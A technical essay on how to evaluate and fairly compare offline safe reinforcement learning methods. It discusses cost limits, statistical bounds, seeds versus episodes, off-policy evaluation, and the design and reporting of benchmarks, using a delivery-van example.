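Averaging can also hide failures in methods that respond to the limit. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) introduces CAPS, which trains one policy to maximise reward and another to minimise cost. At each step, CAPS discards either policy's action if its estimated future cost would take the episode over the limit, then picks the remaining action with the higher estimated reward. If neither action passes, it takes the one with the lower estimated cost. Training doesn't use the limit, so researchers can test the same trained policies at any limit.

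These are some of its normalised costs on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The averages in the last column are calculated here.

| Task | Limit 10 | Limit 30 | Limit 60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.54 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| PointCircle1 | 1.27 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.24 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| PointCircle2 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.57 |

All four averages are below 1, but CAPS exceeds one of the limits on every task. On PointCircle2 it narrowly exceeds the loosest limit, so checking only the strictest one would also miss a failure.

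Chemingui and colleagues also count the safe tasks at each limit separately. They built CAPS on two offline methods, IQL and SAC+BC, which adds a copying term to an online algorithm. The table shows how many of the 38 tasks were safe at the standard limits.

| Method | Averaged over limits | Strictest | Middle | Loosest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS (IQL) | 34 | 28 | 33 | 33 |
| CAPS (SAC+BC) | 30 | 24 | 32 | 35 |
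| CDT | 19 | 16 | 20 | 25 |

Averaged across limits, CAPS (IQL) is safe on 34 tasks, but at the strictest limit it is safe on only 28. Halving that limit reduces the number to 18. The ranking of the two CAPS versions also reverses at the loosest limit, where CAPS (SAC+BC) is safe on more tasks. A firm with one fixed limit needs the result at that limit, because it could choose the wrong version if it relied on the average.

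### How many episodes are enough?

Even at a single limit, the measured cost is only an estimate. Suppose a researcher runs a policy for 20 episodes with a limit of 20, and finds an average cost of 18 with a standard deviation of 15. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the true average is

18 + 1.73 × 15/√20 = 23.8,

where 1.73 is the multiplier for 20 observations. The policy passes on its measured average, but the data are consistent with a true average well over the limit.

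If the average and standard deviation stayed the same, bringing the bound below 20 would take just over 150 episodes. This number grows with the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the average's margin below 20, so it would be about 610 if the measured average were 19.

Even 150 episodes may not be enough. If the true average is exactly 18, the measured average will be higher about half the time, and the policy will then usually fail the test. The researcher would need about 350 episodes for an 80% chance of passing. A simulator can run them easily, but a firm testing a van on public roads would have to accept the risk of each trip.

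### More episodes don't replace more training runs

Episodes from one trained policy show how safe that policy is. They say little about what the method will produce next time, because another run with a different random seed can end in quite different behaviour. If S is the number of training runs and n the number of test episodes per run, the variance of the overall average is

σ_runs²/S + σ_episodes²/(S·n),

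where σ_runs is the standard deviation of the true average cost between trained policies and σ_episodes is the standard deviation between episodes of the same policy. More episodes shrink only the second term. Suppose the two standard deviations are 8 and 15.

| Training runs | Episodes per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 2 | 2.4 |

Running a hundred times as many test episodes barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 60 over 30 training runs halves it. Training usually takes much more computation than testing, so most papers use three runs. But if all three resulting policies are safe, the method could still produce an unsafe policy in up to 63% of runs, at 95% confidence. Getting this bound below 10% would take 29 runs that all produce safe policies.

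Keswani and colleagues report that FOCAL meets the limit on all 26 tasks they evaluated, and they give the standard deviation over three training runs. They don't give an upper bound for each task, but we can calculate one from these figures. If we treat each run's average as one observation, the 95% upper bound exceeds the limit on 13 of the 26 tasks, though by less than 0.02 on three of them. Three runs are too few to tell whether FOCAL is safe on those 13 tasks.

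One task, CarGoal2, does show a failure. FOCAL's normalised cost there is 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10, so one of the three runs must have been close to twice the limit, as with O3SRL on the drone-running task.

Training runs on the same log also don't show how much the result depends on which trips were recorded. If the van driver had recorded a different thousand trips, the method might have learned a less safe policy. Running three seeds on one DSRL dataset doesn't measure this variation. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers it, and Laroche and colleagues measured it by generating a new dataset for every run.

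### Rare, very large costs

The calculations above assume that average costs roughly follow a normal distribution. This assumption can fail badly when a few episodes account for much of the cost. Suppose 99% of the van's trips have a cost of about 8, with a standard deviation of 2, and the other 1% end in a crash with a cost of 500. The true average is 12.9, well over the limit of 10.

In 20 test trips, there is an 82% chance of seeing no crash. If none occurs, the researcher measures an average of about 8 and an upper bound of about 8.8, and wrongly declares the policy safe. The test therefore has an 82% error rate instead of the intended maximum of 5%. With 150 trips, the chance of seeing no crash is still 22%.

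Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. If no episode can cost more than b, the upper bound is

average + b·√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

If the maximum cost is 500 and the measured average is 8, it takes about 94,000 trips to bring the 95% upper bound on the average down to 10. If the maximum is 100, it takes about 3,700. So researchers must either assume that untested trips don't have large costs or test far more trips than they normally run.

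The theory behind CAPS has the same weakness. Chemingui and colleagues prove that, with perfect cost estimates and a limit κ that some policy can meet, the expected cost is at most κ + T·ε, where T is the number of steps. The term ε is the largest difference in lowest achievable future cost between states that the same action might lead to. In a 1,000-step task, an ε of 0.05 adds 50 to the bound. If an action can lead either to a clear road or to an unavoidable crash costing 500, ε is about 500 and the bound is useless. Chemingui and colleagues consider ε small in most of the benchmark tasks, which may be true of simulated robots but is harder to assume of traffic.

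### The limit and the behaviour policy's own cost

A pass or a fail also means little without knowing the cost of the recorded behaviour. For behaviour cloning on CarGoal1, Chemingui and colleagues report a normalised cost of 0.42, which is safe, while Keswani and colleagues report 1.54, which is unsafe. The first figure is an average over limits of 20, 40 and 80, and corresponds to an actual cost of about 14. The second uses a limit of 10 and corresponds to about 15. Cloning produced nearly the same behaviour in both cases, and the verdicts differ only because the limits were different.

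The careful driver's average cost is 3, so at a limit of 40 a policy could have 13 times his average cost and still satisfy the constraint. Almost any method that stays near his behaviour will pass, so passing is very weak evidence of how the method handles the constraint.

A limit of 3.5 leaves a margin of 0.5 above the driver's average. Copying him is still safe, but a method that tries to earn more reward may use up the margin, for instance by following other vehicles slightly more closely. This limit therefore tests whether a method can seek more reward without exceeding it. Checking that takes many trips. If trips have a standard deviation of 10, it takes about 3,000 of them to confirm, at a one-sided 95% confidence level, that a policy with a measured average of 3.2 is under 3.5.

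Copying him fails at a limit of 2, so the method has to find a policy that is safer than the recorded one, and the log may not contain one. Some of his trips will have had a cost below 2, but perhaps only because the roads were empty. If the method fails at this limit, it could be weak, or it could be impossible for any method to learn a safe policy from those trips. The same ambiguity arises with the hasty driver's log at the original limit of 10, since his average cost is 12.

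The ratio of the behaviour policy's average cost to the limit distinguishes these cases. For the careful driver, this ratio is 0.08 at a limit of 40, 0.86 at 3.5 and 1.5 at 2. A count of safe tasks shouldn't combine results at ratios of 0.08 and 1.5 without a warning, because the first limit is very easy to meet and the second may be impossible.

### When the data can't support a policy

A firm that has only a log, and no simulator for testing, has to decide from the log whether to use a new policy, and sometimes the right decision is not to use one. *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (Thomas et al., 2019) builds this option into the algorithm. The algorithm searches for a policy on one part of the log and uses the rest to calculate an upper bound on the policy's average cost, with confidence 1 − δ. If the bound is above κ, the algorithm reports that it found no solution.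 Berducci and Grosu, who build on this work, check a new policy in a similar way but keep the current policy if the new one fails. They describe safety as a property of the algorithm rather than of the trained policy.

Using separate trips to choose a policy and to check it matters because a search through many policies tends to pick one whose cost the data happen to underestimate. Checking that policy on the same trips would repeat the underestimate.

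If the bound is valid, the algorithm returns an unsafe policy with probability at most δ. This does not guarantee that a returned policy is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, if every candidate were unsafe, the test could still pass up to 5% of them by chance, and every returned policy would be unsafe.

The difficult part is calculating the bound, because the recorded trips show the driver's costs and not the new policy's. One common approach, importance sampling, multiplies each trip's cost by

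Π π(a_t|s_t) / πβ(a_t|s_t),

which is how much more likely the new policy was than the driver to take all the actions on that trip. The average of these weighted costs estimates the new policy's cost. But if the new policy is just 10% more likely to take each action over 100 steps, that trip gets a weight of nearly 14,000. A handful of trips can then determine the whole estimate, and the bound becomes so wide that the algorithm returns nothing.

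Estimating cost with fitted Q-evaluation, which learns the value of a given policy from recorded data, also has problems. When Chemingui and colleagues used it to replace CAPS's cost estimates, the new estimates often exceeded the limit, so the policy became too cautious and earned little reward. Reward estimates from fitted Q-evaluation worked about as well as the originals. This fits the earlier point that errors in cost estimates do more harm than errors in reward estimates.

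### Scoring an abstention

An algorithm that always abstains never returns an unsafe policy, so it would rank first if algorithms were compared only by their number of violations. Leaving abstentions out of the results is also misleading, because it favours methods that attempt only the easy cases.

A better score depends on what the firm would do instead. Suppose a researcher generates 20 logs from the careful driver, who earns 70, when the best safe policy would earn 100. A method returns a safe policy for 12 of the logs, with an average reward of 85, and abstains on the other eight. The firm would keep the driver in those eight cases, so the method's overall reward is

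(12 × 85 + 8 × 70) / 20 = 79.

The method closes 30% of the gap between the driver and the best safe policy. Counting only the logs on which it returned a policy would give 50%. A report should give the share of logs on which the method returned an unsafe policy, here zero, alongside the overall figure instead of averaging the two together.

With the hasty driver, abstaining leaves the firm without a safe alternative, because he exceeds the limit himself. The firm then needs more data, a different driver or a different limit. A table of results should show this abstention separately from violations and successes.

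In a simulator, the researcher can run the rejected policy to check whether the abstention was justified. The test is too cautious for the amount of data if most rejected policies were safe, but it did what the firm would want if most were unsafe.

### Is average cost the right standard?

Average cost has practical advantages. Costs add up over steps, so the expected total depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state. This is why BCQ-Lag can enforce the limit with a single weight and COptiDICE with a single weighted sum. By contrast, whether one trip exceeds the limit depends on everything that happened during it, so a policy that must keep 95% of trips under the limit generally needs to track the cost so far. Most published results on DSRL also use average cost, so dropping it would make new methods hard to compare with old ones.

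For some costs, the average is also what people care about. Chemingui and colleagues mention limits on water and nitrogen in farming, where using less on one field can offset using too much on another. Their example of a drone's battery is less convincing. If flights alternate between needing 60% and 130% of a full charge, the average is 95%, but half the flights run out of power.

A limit on average cost lets safe trips offset a crash, even though a safe trip tomorrow doesn't undo a crash today. In principle, researchers can address this by giving a crash a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, so that limiting the average limits the crash rate directly. But a careful driver's log may contain no crashes, which leaves a method with no examples of costly behaviour to learn from. Confirming a crash rate below 1% with 95% confidence would also take about 300 test trips without a crash.

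A firm could instead use two costs, one for crashes and one for close following, which is common enough to learn from. One version of LexiSafe handles several costs by reducing them in order of importance before optimising reward. The firm then doesn't have to decide how many seconds of close following equal one crash, although the method still needs data on crashes to reduce them.

Requiring no violation at any step would avoid the problem with averages, but the careful driver fails that test, with violations in about three seconds of each trip. A policy that passed might have to drive so cautiously that the firm would rather keep the driver. Testing also can't confirm that a policy never commits a violation. If 60 test trips have no violation, the true share of trips with one could still be almost 5%, at 95% confidence. A claim that violations never happen therefore has to rest on an accurate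 model of how the van and the traffic can behave.

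## How to design a fair comparison on reasonably good data

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two methods in a driving simulator for the van firm. The comparison should show how each method's result depends on the recorded behaviour, with the task, the cost limit and the amount of data held fixed. The design below is a proposal, except where a source is named.

### Choose policies, not episodes

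Keeping only the low-cost episodes from a large dataset is an easy way to get safe data, but the result can look much safer than the behaviour that produced it. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 60 in the rest, depending only on where the episode starts. If only the zero-cost episodes are kept, the dataset has an average cost of 0, but a perfect copy of the policy still has an average cost of 30 because it faces the difficult starts half the time. A learned copy could do even worse, because the dataset has no examples of what to do after a difficult start.

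DSRL's goal, button and push tasks have lucky starts like these. For many of these tasks, Liu and colleagues found no clear trade-off between reward and cost in the recorded episodes. The trade-off appears in the training curves of the policies that collected the data, because each point on those curves averages several episodes. It is therefore better to choose a behaviour policy by its average results than by individual episodes.

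Even so, researchers often filter by outcome, as they did to create PROCO's violation-free datasets and the low-cost subsets used to test FOCAL. Seo and colleagues did the same for their main benchmark, labelling each DSRL trajectory by whether its reward and cost passed set thresholds, but their controlled tests used policies trained for the purpose.

A researcher could choose policies as follows:

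1. Train policies in the simulator with online constrained algorithms, under several cost limits, and save copies throughout training. Liu and colleagues provide a library of such algorithms, and report that most can solve a car-circle task in about 10 minutes on four CPUs.
2. Run each saved policy for 20 episodes and shortlist those near the intended reward and cost.
3. Run the shortlisted policies for 1,000 new episodes and choose from these results.
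4. Record fresh episodes from the chosen policy and keep all of them, whatever happened.

The third step matters because a shortlist based on 20 episodes will include policies that scored well only by chance. If the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 15, the standard error is 3.4 after 20 episodes and 0.5 after 1,000.

### Three properties to vary

The proposed experiment varies three properties of the data:

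| Property | Levels |
|---|---|
| Behaviour policy's reward, as a share of the constrained optimum | 50%, 80%, 95% |
| Behaviour policy's average cost, relative to the limit | 0.5, 0.9, 1.5 |
| Source of the data | One policy, or a matched mixture |

There are 18 combinations, or cells. For example, if the cost limit is 10 and the constrained optimum has a reward of 100, one cell has a single policy with a reward of 80 and a cost of 9. The researcher should calculate reward shares with a random policy's reward as zero, since the zero point of a reward scale is often arbitrary.

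If the recorded policy's cost is 0.5 times the limit, a learned policy can incur much more cost and still meet the limit. At 0.9 times the limit, it can incur only slightly more, and at 1.5 times, it must be safer than the recorded policy.

The matched mixture could combine four policies from separate training runs, each with about the same average reward and cost as the single policy. Qin and colleagues did something similar in NeoRL by combining three policies with similar returns. Mixing a slow, safe policy with a fast, unsafe one could match the averages but would also widen the range of outcomes, so the researcher couldn't tell whether the mixing or the wider range affected the result. Separate training runs sometimes produce nearly identical behaviour, so it's worth checking that the four policies take different actions in the same states.

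Every log should contain the same number of steps. Otherwise, a policy that often crashes early would provide less data than one that finishes its trips.

Some cells may be impossible to fill. Suppose the highest return any policy can achieve is 60 at a cost of 5 and 75 at a cost of 10. With a cost limit of 10, the constrained optimum is 75, and 95% of that is about 71. No policy can achieve a return of 71 at a cost of 5, so the researcher should report that cell as empty. Selecting lucky episodes could appear to fill it, but the resulting data would not represent the behaviour of any real policy.

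For each cell, the researcher records five separate datasets, or draws, from the same policies and trains each method on every draw with three random seeds. Each method therefore produces 15 trained policies per cell and 270 per task. All methods should use the same draws so that the researcher can compare their results draw by draw.

Adding two DSRL datasets for the same task, the full mixture and the tempting version, would connect the experiment to the other views about test data. Both would be cut to the size of the other logs and used with the same cost limit. Together they would add 30 runs per method and task. If a method ranked first on the full mixture but not on the single-policy logs, that would provide controlled evidence of a reversal, which is currently missing.

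### How to reduce the number of runs

Comparing two methods and three trained baselines on six tasks across the 18 cells requires training 8,100 policies. By comparison, running seven methods on DSRL's 38 tasks with three limits and three seeds requires training at most 2,394. Liu and colleagues report using over 50,000 CPU hours and 800 GPU hours for their experiments.

The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to start from one cell and change one property at a time. If the starting cell is a single policy at 80% of the optimum and 0.9 times the limit, this design takes six cells and 90 runs per method and task. It can't show whether the properties interact, for example whether a mixture of policies helps more when the behaviour is unsafe.

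Using two levels of each property would still show how the properties interact. Rewards of 50% and 80%, costs of 0.5 and 1.5 times the limit, and both sources of data make eight cells, or 40 runs with five draws per cell and one seed per draw. But this design would drop the cells at 0.9 times the limit, where errors in estimated cost are most likely to turn a safe policy into an unsafe one.

New draws are also more informative than new seeds. Suppose the average cost varies with a standard deviation of 6 between draws and 8 between seeds. Five draws with three seeds each give a standard error of √(6²/5 + 8²/15) = 3.4. Fifteen draws with one seed each also take 15 runs, but give a standard error of √(6²/15 + 8²/15) = 2.6. Recording another log in a simulator is easy, so repeating seeds on the same draw is worthwhile only if the researcher wants to know how much variation comes from training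 itself.

I would use the six-cell version for most comparisons. A researcher working for one firm could test only the cell most like the firm's log and the cells next to it.

### Estimating the constrained optimum

Setting the reward levels requires knowing the constrained optimum. A linear program can find it exactly in a small problem with known transition probabilities, but in a larger simulator the researcher has to estimate it with online training.

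The average reward of the best policy found within the cost limit is a lower bound on the constrained optimum, and combining policies can raise that bound. Suppose the limit on average cost is 10. One policy has an average reward of 90 and an average cost of 6, and another has an average reward of 110 and an average cost of 14. Choosing between them with equal probability before each trip gives an average reward of 100 at an average cost of 10. The constrained optimum is therefore at least 100, even though the second policy exceeds the limit when used alone.

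An upper bound comes from training a policy, without a cost limit, to maximise the score R − λC, where R is the total reward, C the total cost and λ a fixed weight. With λ at 2.5, both policies score 75. If no policy scores higher, none with an average cost of at most 10 can earn more than 75 + 2.5 × 10 = 100. The two bounds agree here, so the optimum is 100. In practice the upper bound is only approximate, because training may miss a policy that scores higher.

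The researcher should repeat the online training with several algorithms and seeds, and check the best policy on new episodes. If an offline method later finds a safe policy with a higher reward, the estimated optimum was too low, and the researcher needs to recalculate every share based on it.

### Four baselines

The experiment needs four baselines, and comparing them with each other can explain a result that any one of them would leave unclear.

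- **The behaviour policy** gives the reward and cost the firm already has. The researcher should run it on new episodes, both with and without any noise added during recording.
- **BC-All** shows how much copying errors matter. If the behaviour policy costs 9 and BC-All costs 12, copying alone was enough to break a limit of 10.
- **BC-Safe** shows whether removing high-cost episodes helps. On a log from one policy it may do little, because it might mostly remove unlucky starts.
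- **An offline reinforcement learning method that ignores cost** shows whether the data alone keep a policy safe. If this method stays within the limit, that cell gives little evidence about how well other methods handle constraints.

The method that ignores cost should use the same underlying algorithm as the method being tested. O3SRL usually runs on top of the offline method TD3+BC, and Chemingui and colleagues tested several fixed weights on cost in the drone-circle task. With the lowest weight and a cost limit of 5, the reward was 0.90 and the cost was 18 times the limit. The full O3SRL method earned a reward of 0.49 with a cost of 0.23 times the limit, so the way it handles cost clearly mattered on that dataset.

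Baselines also need to be implemented correctly. Liu and colleagues say that many earlier implementations of online safe reinforcement learning fell short of their own benchmarks, and that papers using them reported worse results than necessary. A researcher can reduce this risk by first checking that each baseline reproduces its published DSRL scores.

### Tuning with information the user lacks

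Most methods have settings to choose, such as the learning rate or how closely the policy must follow the data. Researchers commonly choose them by doing test runs in the simulator, as the NeoRL team did, but the van firm can't do such runs.

*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses work by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov on test runs that papers use for tuning but don't report. They showed that each algorithm's performance changes with the number of test runs allowed, and concluded that behaviour cloning did better than every other method they compared.

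O3SRL shows how much one setting can matter: the largest weight on cost in the list it picks from, which the user sets. These are some of its normalised costs at a limit of 5, with three choices of the largest weight:

| Task | Largest weight 2 | Largest weight 5 | Largest weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-circle | 7.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Car-circle | 8.07 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Drone-circle | 13.32 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
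| Drone-run | 1.93 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

O3SRL was unsafe on five of the eight Bullet tasks when its largest weight was 2, and safe on all eight when it was 5 or 10. Its reward was lower with 10 than with 5 on six tasks. A firm with only logged data wouldn't know in advance which value it needed.

O3SRL avoids one common use of off-policy evaluation, because its rule for changing the weight doesn't need it. Chemingui and colleagues compare it with an earlier method that had to evaluate policies from the log four times in every round of training, which allowed errors to build up. With O3SRL, someone still has to choose the list of weights and how often to switch between them. Chemingui and colleagues chose a list of five after comparing simulator results for lists of two, five and ten.

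They also point out that choosing one fixed weight would typically require test runs. On the drone-circle task with a limit of 5, the best safe fixed weight earned a reward of 0.47 with no cost, almost the same as O3SRL's 0.49, but the next lower weight had a cost of 2.47 times the limit. At a limit of 40, O3SRL's advantage was larger, at 0.65 against 0.52. Much of O3SRL's value at the strict limit therefore came from not needing to know the right weight beforehand, which a comparison against weights tuned in the simulator would not show.

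### Fitted Q evaluation

A user without a simulator can estimate each candidate policy's reward and cost from the log. Fitted Q evaluation does this by training Q_c towards the same target as BCQ-Lag, c + γ·Q_c(s′, a′), but keeps the policy that chooses the next action a′ fixed. Averaging Q_c over the recorded starting states gives the policy's estimated cost per trip. The same procedure with r in place of c gives its estimated reward.

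Suppose a log has two trips that pass the same junction at the same speed. On one, the driver overtakes a lorry before the junction at a cost of 1, then follows another vehicle too closely after the junction at a cost of 4. On the other, he stays behind the lorry and then leaves a safe gap after the junction, at no cost. A new policy would overtake and then leave a gap. Importance sampling can't estimate its cost from these trips, because neither contains both actions. Fitted Q evaluation estimates a cost of 0 for leaving a gap after the junction, then adds this to the cost of overtaking to get 1 + 0 = 1.

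This works only if the state at the junction includes everything that affects later costs. And if the log has no examples of the driver leaving a gap after that junction, Q_c would have to extrapolate the cost from other situations.

To compare the estimate with a limit on total cost, the researcher should also set γ to 1, so that later costs count in full, and include the remaining time as a state variable.

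### Does it choose good policies?

In an early study, Paine and colleagues (2020) used three algorithms to train policies on ten simulated control tasks. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* reports that they trained 2,560 policies and found that fitted Q evaluation could often rank them without further test runs.

The NeoRL results are much less favourable. The offline estimates that led to such poor choices among policies for the walking robot came from fitted Q evaluation. Over nine datasets, the rank correlation between these estimates and the true results averaged −0.005, where 1 is a perfect ordering and a random ordering would average 0. On all nine datasets, the top-ranked policy did worse than the average candidate.

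More data improved the overall ranking of the policies but not the choice of the top one. On the three datasets with 9,999 trajectories, the correlations were 0.34, 0.10 and 0.30, but the top-ranked policies scored only 0.009, 0.031 and 0.005, where 0 is the worst candidate and 1 is the best. The method may rank most policies fairly well but badly overrate a few poor ones, which then come first.

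Differences between the candidate policies could help explain the conflicting results. The policies in Paine and colleagues' study came from behaviour cloning and two methods with learned value functions. Qin and colleagues also included methods that train inside a learned simulator, which can produce policies quite unlike the recorded behaviour and therefore harder to judge from the log. No controlled test has confirmed this explanation.

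Fitted Q evaluation has its own settings too. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, propose methods for choosing between estimators using theory and data, and report promising results for one method on a simulated control task. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the settings for both learning and evaluation usually need calibration beyond the offline dataset, and that existing methods can't show whether a log is large enough for a reliable estimate. It proposes a measure, calculated entirely from the log, meant to help with both problems. Researchers are still working on how to choose an estimator, most recently in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026).

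A simpler option is to use the value estimates a method learns during training. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which trains policies for holding buses at stops, selects a policy by its average estimated value at the end of training. Some of the settings tested produced policies with very low actual returns, so the choice matters in that application too. The drawback is that the same estimation errors that led to a bad policy during training may also give that policy a high score.

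These tests concern reward. Cost estimates also have to be accurate in absolute terms, and the CAPS experiment showed that fitted Q evaluation can also fail when estimating cost.

### A rule for choosing settings offline

Despite these problems, a fair comparison should include a version in which each method's settings come from the log alone. One possible procedure is:

1. Set aside a fifth of the trips and train each candidate policy on the rest.
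2. Use the trips set aside to estimate each candidate's reward and cost with fitted Q evaluation.
3. Apply the same procedure to a cloned copy of the behaviour policy, and compare its estimated cost with the recorded cost.
4. Reject any candidate whose estimated cost plus a margin for error exceeds the limit.
5. Choose the remaining candidate with the highest estimated reward. If none remains, return no policy.

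The third step resembles a protocol in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which first calibrates evaluation methods on policies of known quality. The van firm has one such policy, its driver's. If his recorded cost is 9 and the estimate for his cloned policy is 7.5, the margin should be at least 1.5. A candidate with an estimated cost of 8.8 would then fail at a limit of 10, because adding the margin gives 10.3. The error could be larger for policies that behave less like him, so passing the test doesn't guarantee safety.

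Afterwards, the researcher can run all the candidates in the simulator and see what this procedure missed. The best safe candidate shows how well the method could have done with perfect information. Papers should report that result separately, because the firm couldn't have obtained it.

A firm willing to risk a few test drives falls between these two cases. For this firm, the researcher could also report results with one, five and 20 test drives, counting any cost incurred during them.

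### Equal tuning budgets

Every method, including the baselines, should get the same number of candidate settings. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* found that most of the improvement in continuous-control tasks came within the first 25 to 50 settings, although the ranking of methods took longer to settle. In 92% of algorithm-dataset combinations, changing the settings caused more variation than changing the random seed, so extra seeds can't make up for a poor choice of settings.

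Simple baselines need tuning too, since a new method can look much better than behaviour cloning simply because nobody tuned the cloning. The study notes that cloning often ranked near the bottom in an earlier comparison, but ranked closer to the middle in the study's own continuous-control results after tuning.

Trying 25 settings on one draw in each of the six cells adds 150 runs per method and task, bringing the total to 240. The researcher would then reuse each cell's chosen settings on its other draws. This is a compromise, since a real firm would choose its settings using its own log.

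Giving each method the same number of tuning trials may still favour a method whose default settings came from earlier tests on the same tasks. The safest remedy is to choose the defaults and the range of settings to try on different tasks. Another option is to use one set of values for every task. Liu and colleagues did this for CDT, and Seo and colleagues used a single value for DexDICE's main safety setting on all 38 DSRL tasks. This greatly reduces the amount of tuning needed, provided the researchers don't choose the shared values from the test results.

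### What to report

The following table shows an example report for one cell. **The methods and all the numbers are invented.** The cost limit is 10, the constrained optimum is 100, and a single policy that earns 80 at a cost of 9 produced the data. Method B is allowed to return no policy, and when it returns none, its averages use the behaviour policy.

| Policy or method | Reward | Gap closed | Average cost (95% upper bound) | Unsafe policies | No policy returned | Reward if tuned in simulator |
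|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 80 | 0% | 9.0 (9.5) | – | – | – |
| BC-All | 78 | −10% | 9.4 (10.2) | 4 of 15 | 0 | 79 |
| BC-Safe | 74 | −30% | 7.8 (8.7) | 1 of 15 | 0 | 75 |
| Offline method ignoring cost | 104 | Unsafe | 17.0 (18.9) | 15 of 15 | 0 | 110 |
| Method A | 88 | 40% | 8.6 (9.7) | 2 of 15 | 0 | 90 |
| Method B | 84 | 20% | 6.9 (7.8) | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 93 |

For the trained methods, the upper bound treats the average for each of the five draws as one observation, because policies trained on the same draw aren't independent. BC-All's average cost is under the limit, but its upper bound isn't, so the result doesn't establish that BC-All is safe on average. The method that ignores cost is far over the limit, which confirms that this cell tests how methods handle the constraint.

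Method A gets more reward than Method B when the settings for both are chosen from the log, but less when they are chosen using the simulator. If a paper reported only the last column, a firm that cares most about reward and has no simulator would pick the wrong method. A firm that can't accept an unsafe policy might still prefer Method B, since two of Method A's 15 policies exceeded the limit.

A second table should show how the results change with the data. **These numbers are also invented.** The rewards are percentages of the constrained optimum, and each cell has 15 training runs.

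| Behaviour reward | Behaviour cost ÷ limit | Source | Method A: reward | Method A: unsafe | Method B: reward | Method B: unsafe | Method B: no policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.9 | One policy | 88% | 2 | 84% | 0 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.9 | One policy | 71% | 3 | 58% | 0 | 2 |
| 95% | 0.9 | One policy | 93% | 4 | 95% | 0 | 12 |
| 80% | 0.5 | One policy | 90% | 0 | 85% | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 1.5 | One policy | 89% | 11 | 70% | 2 | 6 |
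| 80% | 0.9 | Mixture | 94% | 1 | 90% | 0 | 1 |

In the row where the behaviour policy's cost is 1.5 times the limit, Method B's reward is calculated from only the nine policies it returned, because the behaviour policy isn't a safe substitute there.

The careful driver's log is closest to the row with a cost of 0.5 times the limit, where Method A earns more and both methods are safe in every run. The relevant row for the hasty driver's firm has a cost of 1.5 times the limit. In that row, Method A is unsafe in 11 of 15 runs, while Method B is unsafe in two and returns no policy in six. Averaged over all six rows, Method A earns 87.5% of the optimum and is unsafe in 21 of 90 runs, but these averages would mislead both firms.
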